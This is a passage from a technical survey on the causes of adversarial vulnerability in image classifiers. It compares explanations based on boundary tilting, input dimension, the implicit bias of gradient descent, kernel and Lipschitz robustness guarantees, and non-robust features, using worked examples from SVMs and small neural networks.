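Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a linear classifier is fragile when its boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. If two classes of points lie on the left and right halves of a sheet of paper, a flat boundary can cut through the paper at a right angle or lean over until it almost lies along the paper. Both boundaries separate the points equally well, but the leaning one passes just above or below every point. An attacker can push a point across it with a tiny step off the paper, a direction in which the data do not vary.

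They measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and θ the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line from i to j. For classes of equal size, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* derives the average distance from the training images to the boundary as

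½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where misclassified images count as negative distances. The average is greatest when θ is zero and approaches zero as θ approaches 90 degrees.

Tilting a classifier's boundary by a large angle may hardly affect its accuracy. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, Gaussian data has a million times less variance in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels.

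Overfitting can produce such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, an SVM that tolerated some training errors tilted by 3 degrees. An SVM that had to fit every training image tilted by 87 degrees, which leaves an average distance of about 5% of the maximum. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs. This weakens Tanay and Griffin's own argument that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in different ways, since a badly regularised linear classifier can fail much as a network does.

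They found the same pattern with real 3s and 7s. As they raised the SVM's error penalty C from 0.00001 to 10, the tilt grew from about 4 to 83 degrees, which corresponds to an eightfold drop in average distance. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01, so up to that point tilting made the classifier more accurate as well as more fragile. Beyond it, the SVM overfitted and became less accurate and less robust.

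All of these classifiers are SVMs, so training with the hinge loss and a norm penalty does not guarantee robustness. The penalty also has to correspond to distances between images. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, then chose the C that gave the best accuracy. The SVM had a test error of only 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its predictions. The rescaling had put enormous weight on directions in which the original images hardly varied.

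The angle is a less complete measure of robustness under the max norm. In the example with 9,900 noise pixels, the stray weights tilt the boundary by about 26 degrees and reduce the Euclidean distance to it only from 5 to 4.5, but they reduce the max-norm distance from 0.5 to 0.08. The choice of norm therefore determines whether this classifier looks robust, although Tanay and Griffin treated that choice as a technical point of little practical importance.

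### Dimension and misalignment together

Recent theory combines the two explanations. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studied a linear classifier with weights ŵ, trained to learn a true linear rule with weights w*. The paper called an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true rule's score unchanged. This excludes perturbations that really make an input more like the other class.

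A consistent perturbation has to be at right angles to w*, so it can only exploit the part of ŵ that is also at right angles to w*. If we call this part ŵ⊥, a consistent attack with a Euclidean budget of ε exists exactly when

ε ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|

If the learned weights point in precisely the right direction, ŵ⊥ is zero and no consistent attack can succeed, whatever the number of dimensions. Otherwise dimension matters a great deal. For inputs made of d independent Gaussian features, scaled to a typical length of 1, the probability that an attack exists is

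2Φ(ε √d √(1 − m²)) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*. If m is 0.5 and the attacker can make a change a tenth as long as a typical input, the probability is 22% with 10 features, 61% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. Even if m is 0.99, the probability is 34% with 1,000 features.

Vilucchio and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, even the best possible method cannot recover the true direction exactly from limited data. Some vulnerability is therefore unavoidable, although the assumptions exclude cases such as sparse rules, where exact recovery is sometimes possible.

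Independent features are the opposite extreme from Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, because each new feature adds another chance for error. Real images, whose pixels are strongly correlated, lie in between. Vilucchio and colleagues also analysed data whose variance is concentrated in a few directions. For a fixed m, this concentration made attacks less likely to exist. Misplaced weight did more harm in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones, as the tilting explanation predicts.

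### Whether the argument carries over to networks

For a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. A small max-norm attack raises the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) used this approximation to correct the original estimate of how vulnerability grows with the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues had held the average weight constant as n increased. In practice, designers start training with weights that are typically about 1/√n in size, so that a unit's output does not grow with the number of its inputs. The attack's effect is then proportional to εn × 1/√n = ε√n, so an image with 100 times as many pixels makes the attack 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times.

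Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds at the start of training for a wide range of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. In their experiments it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation weakened and eventually removed it. These results go against both sides of the earlier dispute. Vulnerability does grow with dimension in typical networks, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted, and the growth can be avoided.

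Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of dimension by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes. Across a range of network designs, attacks on larger images needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. This seems to conflict with the result for enlarged digits, but interpolation adds almost no detail, whereas a high-resolution photograph contains fine detail that its smaller versions lack, and a network may learn to rely on it. The networks also differ from linear SVMs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

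Some evidence suggests that something like boundary tilting occurs in networks. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that earlier studies consistently found that adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the surface on which the data lie. One of those studies found that vulnerability increased with the number of directions leading off the surface. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in a way that resembles boundary tilting. If so, better regularisation could help. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* tested this with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Raising the penalty on the weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attackers needed larger perturbations. But the penalty seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear, so the result may not extend to large networks.

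The best support for the linear view comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that a network's vulnerability is closely related to its average gradient size. The linear approximation accounted for most of the damage from small perturbations, so Goodfellow and colleagues were largely right about how such attacks work.

The approximation shows that the loss is steep, but this does not imply that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The black-and-white classifier is perfectly linear and very hard to fool, because its slope is small compared with the inputs' distance from the boundary. A more nonlinear function could be steeper or gentler at the same point. Nonlinearity protects an input only if it makes the score level off before the attacker reaches the boundary, and it can just as easily make the score change faster.

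## The view that training makes the difference

A network of a given design can compute many functions, some steep near the data and some gentle, and training determines which one it computes. Nar and colleagues argued in 2019 that training is a major cause of adversarial examples. They started from the premise that networks and SVMs differ in how they are trained as well as in their nonlinearity.

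### What each training problem determines

Nar and colleagues found it odd that a network's decision boundary often ends up extremely close to the training points, even though training is meant to keep it reasonably far away.

The SVM's training problem is convex and the network's is not, but that is only part of the contrast. Logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, is also a convex problem. But if some linear boundary separates the classes, the loss has no minimum, because doubling all the weights of a correct classifier always reduces it further. Gradient descent makes the weights grow forever, and the final boundary depends on the direction in which they grow. Soudry and colleagues identified this direction in 2018. In the form that Nar and colleagues use, it is the solution of

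minimise ‖w‖² + b² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point

An SVM that allows no training errors solves the same problem without the b² term. The SVM therefore maximises the margin, while gradient descent gives a smaller margin because it also keeps b small.

### The margin lost to an offset

The main theorem of Nar and colleagues concerns data that lie in an affine subspace, which is a flat surface that need not pass through the origin. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that every training point, whatever its class, has the same component Δₖ along rₖ. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve. If we scale w and b so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2, the margin after training with cross-entropy is at most

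1 / √(1/γ² + b² Σₖ Δₖ²)

A component that all the points share carries no information about the class, so any weight on it only tilts the boundary. Gradient descent still gives it weight, because a constant component affects the score in the same way as the bias b.

Suppose the two classes have one training point each, at (11, 1) and (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, with w = (1, 0), b = −10 and a margin of 1. The second coordinate is always 1, so its weight gets exactly the same updates as the bias. In the limit they split the −10 equally, and gradient descent tends to w = (1, −5) and b = −5. The scores are 11 − 5 − 5 = 1 and 9 − 5 − 5 = −1, so both points are on the correct side. But the margin is 1/√(1² + 5²) = 1/√26, or about 0.196, which is exactly the theorem's bound and less than a fifth of the best possible margin.

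Centring the data removes the loss of margin. If we subtract the average point, (10, 1), the classes move to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and gradient descent tends to w = (1, 0), b = 0, with a margin of 1. In any data set, centring sets every Δₖ to zero, so the extra term in the bound disappears. The penalty on b may still tilt the boundary in directions where the data do vary.

The example is a weaker case against cross-entropy than it seems, because the poor boundary comes from the treatment of the bias. A hard-margin SVM that penalised b² as well as ‖w‖² would solve the same problem and so have the same boundary.

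Nar and colleagues also remarked that the margin is more likely to be poor when the data occupy fewer dimensions, because there are then more constant components and Σ Δₖ² could be much larger. This overlooks that b changes too. If we give the two points m constant coordinates, all equal to 1, instead of just one, b becomes −10/(1 + m) and ‖w‖² becomes 1 + 100m/(1 + m)²:

| Constant coordinates | b | Margin |
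|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.196 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.243 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.316 |
| 99 | −0.1 | 0.709 |
| 999 | −0.01 | 0.954 |

The margin is smallest with one constant coordinate and recovers as more are added, because the offset is spread over many weights, so each can be tiny. By contrast, moving both classes away from the origin along the first coordinate steadily shrinks the margin. With points at (101, 1) and (99, 1), it falls to about 0.02.

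### From data points to learned features

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and its inputs, called features, are the outputs of the layer before. Nar and colleagues applied their theorem to these features and measured how many dimensions the features occupy. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 images. When they used gradient descent with momentum, the features lay in two dimensions. Almost all the variance lay in 20 of the 84 principal components when they used either Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, or batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. They also proved that the features have rank at most one if they come from a linear layer whose weights start at zero.

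However, the theorem does not imply a smaller margin just because the features have low rank. The sum Σ Δₖ² is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace, however many dimensions the subspace has. The rank-one features in the proof all lie on a line through the origin, so this distance is zero and the bound allows the best possible margin. ReLU features are never negative, so their average is usually some way from the origin, and it is plausible that their subspace is too. But Nar and colleagues reported only the subspace's dimension, not its distance from the origin, so we cannot work out from their measurements how much margin the network lost.

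### Differential training

To avoid the problem, Nar and colleagues proposed differential training, which applies the loss to differences between pairs of points from opposite classes. In the example, the difference between the two points is (2, 0). The constant coordinate cancels, so gradient descent never puts weight on it. The bias also cancels, so the experimenter sets it afterwards by placing the boundary halfway between the classes. Nar and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent with the logistic loss on these differences converges in direction to the maximum-margin SVM.

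For networks, the same loss failed to produce a large margin in input space. They then replaced it with a squared loss,

Σ (s(x) − s(y) − 1)²

where s is the network's score without the bias and the sum runs over pairs of images x and y from opposite classes. This did produce a large margin. As a partial explanation, they suggested that training with squared error favours functions with a small Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input moves.

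They compared this loss with cross-entropy on the plane and horse images in CIFAR-10, again with a four-layer convolutional network. Both versions fitted the training images perfectly. Accuracy on clean test images was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. Projected gradient descent easily fooled the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but it needed large ones to fool the differentially trained network on most images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, gave a similar result. The published attack results are curves without exact figures. The differentially trained network did almost equally well on attacked training and test images, whereas adversarially trained networks often do much worse on attacked test images.

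This is better evidence about training than a comparison between a network and an SVM, because the architecture and data stayed the same. But the experiment changed both the pairing of images and the form of the loss. Nar and colleagues did not report a network trained with squared error on single images, which would have separated the two effects. The logistic loss failed on pairs, which suggests that pairing alone has little effect, even though pairing is what removes the flaw described in the theorem. The test also covered only two classes and one small network, and it included no black-box attack, so gradient masking is hard to rule out.

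The role of cross-entropy remains uncertain. Kernel logistic regression uses the same kind of loss, yet Yadav and colleagues found it robust in their experiments, so the loss does not make every model fragile. Nar and colleagues themselves expected other common losses to fail on networks with low-dimensional features, because those losses would still leave some directions in weight space unpenalised.

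### The SVM's penalty as protection against an adversary

SVM training may also contribute to robustness directly, through the penalty on the size of the function. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who can move the training points. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) states the result compactly. For a linear classifier, minimising

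c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

gives the same answer as minimising the largest value that

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · (xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

can take when the adversary chooses the disturbances δᵢ, subject to Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

The proof is short. Moving a point by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so the disturbances raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. The adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose loss rises in proportion to the distance it moves. The theorem assumes that no linear boundary separates the training data, which guarantees that such a point exists. An ordinary SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖, but for each value of its error weight C, some value of c gives the same classifier.

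This adversary is much weaker than the attacker in most experiments, because it has one budget for the entire training set. If c is 1 and there are 10,000 training points, the adversary can move one point by a distance of 1, or every point by 0.0001. An attacker at test time can move every input by the full budget. The penalty on the weights also has to match the norm that measures the disturbances. The usual Euclidean penalty matches Euclidean disturbances, while protection against max-norm disturbances requires a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

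Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, gave the adversary a separate budget for each example, but let it perturb the feature vector Φ(x) instead of the input. For squared loss, the worst case has an exact formula:

max over ‖d‖ ≤ δ of (y − ⟨f, Φ(x) + d⟩)² = (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

The norm ‖f‖ is the quantity that kernel machines usually penalise, so a small norm limits the damage from any perturbation in feature space.

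How much this is worth in input space depends on the kernel. For the RBF kernel, the squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 − 2k(x, x′). A feature-space budget of δ, if it is below √2, therefore covers every input perturbation with a Euclidean length up to

σ √(−2 ln(1 − δ²/2))

Ribeiro and colleagues print δ where this derivation gives δ², which looks like a slip. With δ = 0.5, the derived formula gives about 0.52σ. If the length scale σ is 5, the guarantee covers input changes of up to 2.6, but if σ is 0.1, it covers only 0.05. The guarantee is also conservative, since most perturbed feature vectors do not correspond to any input, so an attacker cannot produce them.

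In a network, training can also change the feature map so that a tiny change in the pixels produces a large change in the features. A wide margin in the last layer then offers little protection, and Nar and colleagues gave this as one reason the logistic loss on pairs failed. Even for SVMs, the theory does not measure robustness in practice. Yadav and colleagues noted that Xu and colleagues considered only feature-space perturbations and gave no empirical evidence. Tanay and Griffin's rescaled SVM had both the hinge loss and the norm penalty, yet it failed under perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸.

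### Which networks gradient descent selects

More recently, theorists have studied whether gradient descent produces fragile networks even when robust ones exist. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Most of the proofs concern ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

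They start from a result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Suppose that gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss reaches a loss low enough that every training point is correctly classified. The network's parameters θ then grow without limit, and their direction tends to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

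where N(x) is the network's score. Such a point need not be the true minimum. For a linear classifier without a bias, this problem maximises the distance from the boundary to the data. For a network, it only keeps the parameters small, and small parameters do not guarantee a large distance.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrated the difference with a simple data set. With 784 inputs, it has 784 training points, each with a value of 28 in one coordinate and zero everywhere else. The points with their nonzero value in the first 392 coordinates form one class, and the rest form the other. Consider two networks that have one hidden unit per coordinate and subtract the total output of the second half of the units from that of the first half:

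- In one network, unit j computes ReLU(xⱼ/14 − 1), so it stays off until its coordinate exceeds 14.
- In the other, unit j computes ReLU(xⱼ/28), so it turns on as soon as its coordinate is positive.

Both networks give every training point a score of exactly 1 or −1. An attacker has to move a point by a Euclidean distance of 14 to fool the first network, but only 1.4 to fool the second, by raising each of the 392 coordinates of the opposite class by about 0.07. Yet the second network does better on the training objective because it has smaller weights and no biases, while the thresholds that make the first network robust require larger parameters.

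Vardi and colleagues studied data sets of d-dimensional points that are nearly perpendicular to each other and have length √d. They proved that a robust network exists for such data, which an attacker can fool only with perturbations of a size proportional to √d, but that gradient flow always tends to a network that fails under perturbations of size about √(d/m), where m is the number of training points. A single perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the point, fools the network on every training point, and the same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow could reach. This matches the finding that, in practice, some perturbations work on many images and some transfer between models.

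The proof applies only when there are fewer training points than input dimensions, and it covers only attacks on the training points. In experiments with random data, Vardi and colleagues found similar fragility with up to d^1.5 training points, where d is the number of input dimensions, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained these networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much further than people train networks in practice.

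*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test data and large training sets. The data form k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, with a constant fraction of the clusters in each class. Gradient flow tends towards a network that classifies new points accurately but fails under perturbations of size about √(d/k), although a network exists that withstands perturbations of √d/8. The same bias that prevents harmful overfitting also makes the network fragile. According to the paper, this is because the trained network responds to changes in the directions of all k clusters, as a linear classifier does, while the robust network responds only to the cluster that the input belongs to.

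That explanation brings the training view close to the linear view. In these settings, the network could have computed a more local function, but training led it to one that behaves much like a linear classifier near the data.

### Averaged features

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied what individual hidden units learn. Their data have K subclasses with perpendicular centres of length 1, grouped into two classes, and the training labels give only the class. If training starts from very small weights, the units first change direction while staying small, then grow. In the first phase, every example that activates a ReLU unit has equal weight in that unit's update, so the unit turns towards the average of its class. A network made of such units fails at perturbations of about 1/√K, or 0.32 for 10 subclasses and 0.1 for 100.

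Min and Vidal then changed the activation function so that examples pointing in nearly the same direction as a unit influence its training more strongly. This polynomial ReLU raises the unit's ordinary output to a power p and rescales the result. When p is at least 3, each unit tends to align with a single subclass, and the resulting network withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71, regardless of K. Min and Vidal proved these robustness figures for idealised classifiers. They also proved that units tend towards the directions those classifiers use in the first phase of training, but only for a simplified data set containing just the subclass centres. They conjectured that training ends at the idealised classifiers, and their simulations supported this.

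The new activation function also improved the robustness of a network trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with slightly higher clean accuracy. That network began with ordinary starting weights and its units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. The result also complicates the claim that training is the cause of fragility, because the same training method gave fragile or robust networks depending on the activation function.

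*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in a closely related setting. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one covers gradient descent with a finite number of steps. After training, every hidden unit's weights are close to an average of the cluster centres in one class. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls almost to zero under perturbations of size about √(d/k).

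Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels remove the problem. If the network is trained to predict which cluster each point belongs to, its units learn separate clusters, and combining its outputs gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. The labels alone do not guarantee robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that predicts the clusters accurately. In this setting, the implicit bias of gradient descent favours the robust solution.

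To test this on images, they trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either two labels or the usual ten, and evaluated both versions on the two-class task. The version trained with ten labels was more robust to Euclidean attacks on both data sets. The comparison isolates one aspect of training fairly well, because the images and most of the architecture stayed the same. But ordinary image classifiers are trained with ten or more labels and are still fragile, so coarse labels can only be part of the explanation. The classes might need dividing further, for example by the pose or colour of the object, but the experiment did not test that.

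The assumptions of the four results differ in ways that affect how far they apply:

| | Data | Network and training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular training points, fewer than the input dimensions | Any width; gradient flow, in the limit | Proved for attacks on training points |
| Frei and colleagues | Clusters with nearly perpendicular centres | Any width; gradient flow, in the limit | Proved for test points |
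| Min and Vidal | Tight subclasses with exactly perpendicular centres | Wide; gradient flow from very small weights | First phase proved on simplified data; end point conjectured |
| Li and colleagues | Clusters with exactly perpendicular centres; d at least of order k¹⁰ | Only the first layer trains; small starting weights and small steps | Proved for a finite number of steps |

All four concern networks with a single hidden layer, and real images do not form perpendicular clusters. The results prove that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists, but they do not prove that this is why deep networks misclassify photographs.

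### Slow progress towards robust solutions

Implicit bias can also favour robustness and still help very little. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at zero, and gradient descent converges to it. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from zero shrinks no faster than 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the distance after a million steps is still half what it was after 1,000. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, although their proof covers only this one.

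This also matters for the cross-entropy example and the theorems about gradient flow, because they describe the limit that training approaches if it never stops. Training of a real network may stop long before then, with a boundary that is better or worse than the one at the limit.

Training on perturbed inputs changes the direction to which gradient descent converges. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses logistic regression in which an attacker perturbs every training point within a max-norm budget. Gradient descent then converges to the direction with the largest margin after the attack. An earlier proof needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs. The new analysis removes that requirement and gives a faster rate of convergence. There is no comparable guarantee for networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout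 network much more robust through adversarial training.

### A kernel SVM on the same data

Frei and colleagues pointed out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, would be robust on tightly clustered data where a trained network is fragile. This might suggest that an RBF SVM would be robust there too, since it is also local and its training cannot get stuck in an inferior solution.

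Whether a kernel SVM is robust depends on its length scale. The 784 points in the example above are all 39.6 apart. Because of this symmetry, an SVM gives each point the same weight and sets b to zero, so we can calculate how far an attacker has to move a point to change its classification. With σ = 7, the distance is about 20, which is halfway to a point in the other class and as good as any classifier can do. With σ = 39.6, it is about 1.3, slightly less than for the fragile network. The wider kernel makes the score almost linear over the relevant distances, so the attacker can again add up tiny changes in hundreds of directions. Both SVMs use the hinge loss, penalise the norm and reach the global optimum of their training problem.

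## The view that architecture and learned features make the difference

The two SVMs in the last example differed only in length scale, yet one withstood perturbations about 15 times as large as the other did. Fragility therefore depends on the functions a model can compute and the features it uses to compute them, as well as on training.

### What the kernel norm guarantees

The bound given earlier for an RBF SVM's score follows in two steps. Write the kernel as k(x, z) = exp(−g‖x − z‖²), where g = 1/(2σ²), and write ‖f‖ for the function's norm in the kernel's space, called ‖w‖ earlier. Leaving out the bias, the score is f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

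|f(x) − f(z)| = |⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(z)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖

This step works for any kernel, as *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) shows. To get from distances between features to distances between inputs, we can use a formula given in *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) and insert the RBF kernel:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, z) + k(z, z) = 2 − 2 exp(−g‖x − z‖²)

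Since 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t, the right-hand side is at most 2g‖x − z‖². Therefore

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2g) ‖x − z‖

At the decision boundary the score is zero, so the distance from x to the boundary is at least

|f(x)| / (‖f‖ √(2g))

A bias term cancels in the difference between two scores, so the guarantee still holds if |f(x)| includes the bias and ‖f‖ leaves it out.

The guaranteed distance can be far smaller than the true distance. In the example with 784 points, all 39.6 apart, the SVM with σ = 7 has a guaranteed distance of 0.25 and a true distance of about 20. The SVM with σ = 39.6 has a guaranteed distance of 0.89 and a true distance of about 1.3. Ranking the two SVMs by their guaranteed distances would put them in the wrong order. The guarantee is so loose for the narrower kernel because all 784 support vectors add to ‖f‖, even though only one has much effect on the score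 near any given training point.

The bound also doesn't explain which kernels are more robust in practice. For the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), the distance between features grows like the square root of ‖x − z‖ when x and z are close. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the norm gives no bound proportional to ‖x − z‖. Yet Yadav and colleagues found that robustness fell as they made the kernel smoother, moving from the Laplacian towards the Gaussian.

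### What the layer norms guarantee

A network's layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which stretches Euclidean distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, ‖W‖. A ReLU never stretches distances. For a network with L layers, the matching bound is therefore

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − z‖

and the distance to the boundary is at least |f(x)| divided by the product of the norms. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), gives this bound for fully connected and convolutional layers.

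The product of the layers' norms is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound allows the output to change 100 times as fast as the input, but the network as a whole never stretches any distance. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, according to *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), so researchers usually compute upper and lower bounds instead.

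Even the exact Lipschitz constant would be a poor measure of robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pointed out that an ideal classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its slope is very high only far from the data. They instead bounded the slope within a ball around each input. For networks with one hidden layer, the resulting guarantees were up to eight times as large as those from the product of norms.

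Hein and Andriushchenko also derived local guarantees for Gaussian kernel machines, and trained both kinds of model with the cross-entropy loss. On MNIST, the kernel machines had weaker guarantees than the networks. They thought this was most likely because their kernel bound was looser, since it takes the worst case for each pair of training points separately and adds these up. So we can't use the guarantees to judge which kind of model is more robust.

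Still, an SVM directly penalises ‖f‖, the factor that appears in its bound, while the usual weight penalty for a network adds up the squared weights, which limits the product of the layer norms only indirectly. But other penalties can work better than the kernel norm. When Hein and Andriushchenko replaced it with a penalty on the slopes of the score differences at the training points, their kernel machines had lower test error and attackers needed larger perturbations.

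### Predictive features that are easy to disturb

A network can also be fragile because of what it has learned to look for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this to the data. They defined a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of −1 and +1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if

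E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but fails this second condition.

Suppose that one pixel is 0.01 brighter than average in every image of one class and 0.01 darker in every image of the other. After scaling, this feature always equals the label, 1 or −1, so it predicts the class perfectly. But an attacker with a max-norm budget of 8/255 can move it from 1 to about −2. Nobody would notice the pixel, but a training method that rewards only accuracy does not favor features such as the shape of an animal's ears over it.

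To show that real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They assigned each CIFAR-10 class a different target class, perturbed every image slightly until a standard network predicted the target, and then relabelled the image with the target, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though the features a person could see in the training images were paired with the wrong class. With random target classes, accuracy was 63.3%, but this result is slightly less convincing because the perturbations may carry some information about visible features.

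Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the images in a data set to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy on the original test set. They concluded that fragility "does not stem from using a specific model class or a specific training method".

Non-robust features could also explain transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. When they trained the same architectures normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the mislabelled images.

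Later work disputes how much this account explains. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really features, arguing that a model should be able to learn good general representations from real ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causing them to interfere with each other. In support of the original account, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that non-robust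 features are also common in medical data.

The architecture also affects which robust features a model can learn. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 robust models of each of several designs and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong. MobileNet-V2, a small network, had 8,979 such images, and the much larger WRN-34-10 had 1,559. Both designs were trained on the same images, so the data alone can't determine what a model learns robustly.

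If fragility came from the data alone, a kernel SVM trained on the same images should be fragile too. SVMs are often less fragile than networks, and non-robust features could explain this only if SVMs rely on them less, which is plausible for an RBF kernel. In the example above, the telltale pixel adds only 0.0004 to the squared distance between images of different classes, much less than ordinary variation in the other pixels does. A network, however, can learn to give that pixel a large weight.

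A theorem by Ilyas and colleagues also supports this view. They proved that, for two Gaussian classes with a fixed total variance, an attacker with a Euclidean penalty does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. In that case, the distances the classifier learns from the data match those that constrain the attacker. An RBF kernel uses Euclidean distance from the start, although an SVM with a large enough norm can still exploit faint patterns.

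A direct test would be to train an RBF SVM on the mislabelled images. High accuracy on ordinary test images would show that it can use non-robust features. If it learned the visible features instead, it would tend to give test images the wrong target class, and its accuracy would fall below the 10% expected by chance. Ilyas and colleagues trained only networks, and nobody seems to have run the test with an SVM. The closest evidence comes from Recursive Feature Machines, kernel machines that learn features. Yadav and colleagues found that further rounds of feature learning made a version with a Laplacian kernel less robust, but they did not check whether it had learned non-robust features.

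### Decisions based on compressed features

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that the fragility comes from the network rather than the data. In their account, a network bases its decision on a small part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker has to change only that part. A "non-robust" feature may then be part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would be a mistake. They also cite the finding in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that networks trained on supposedly robust features still fail under stronger attacks.

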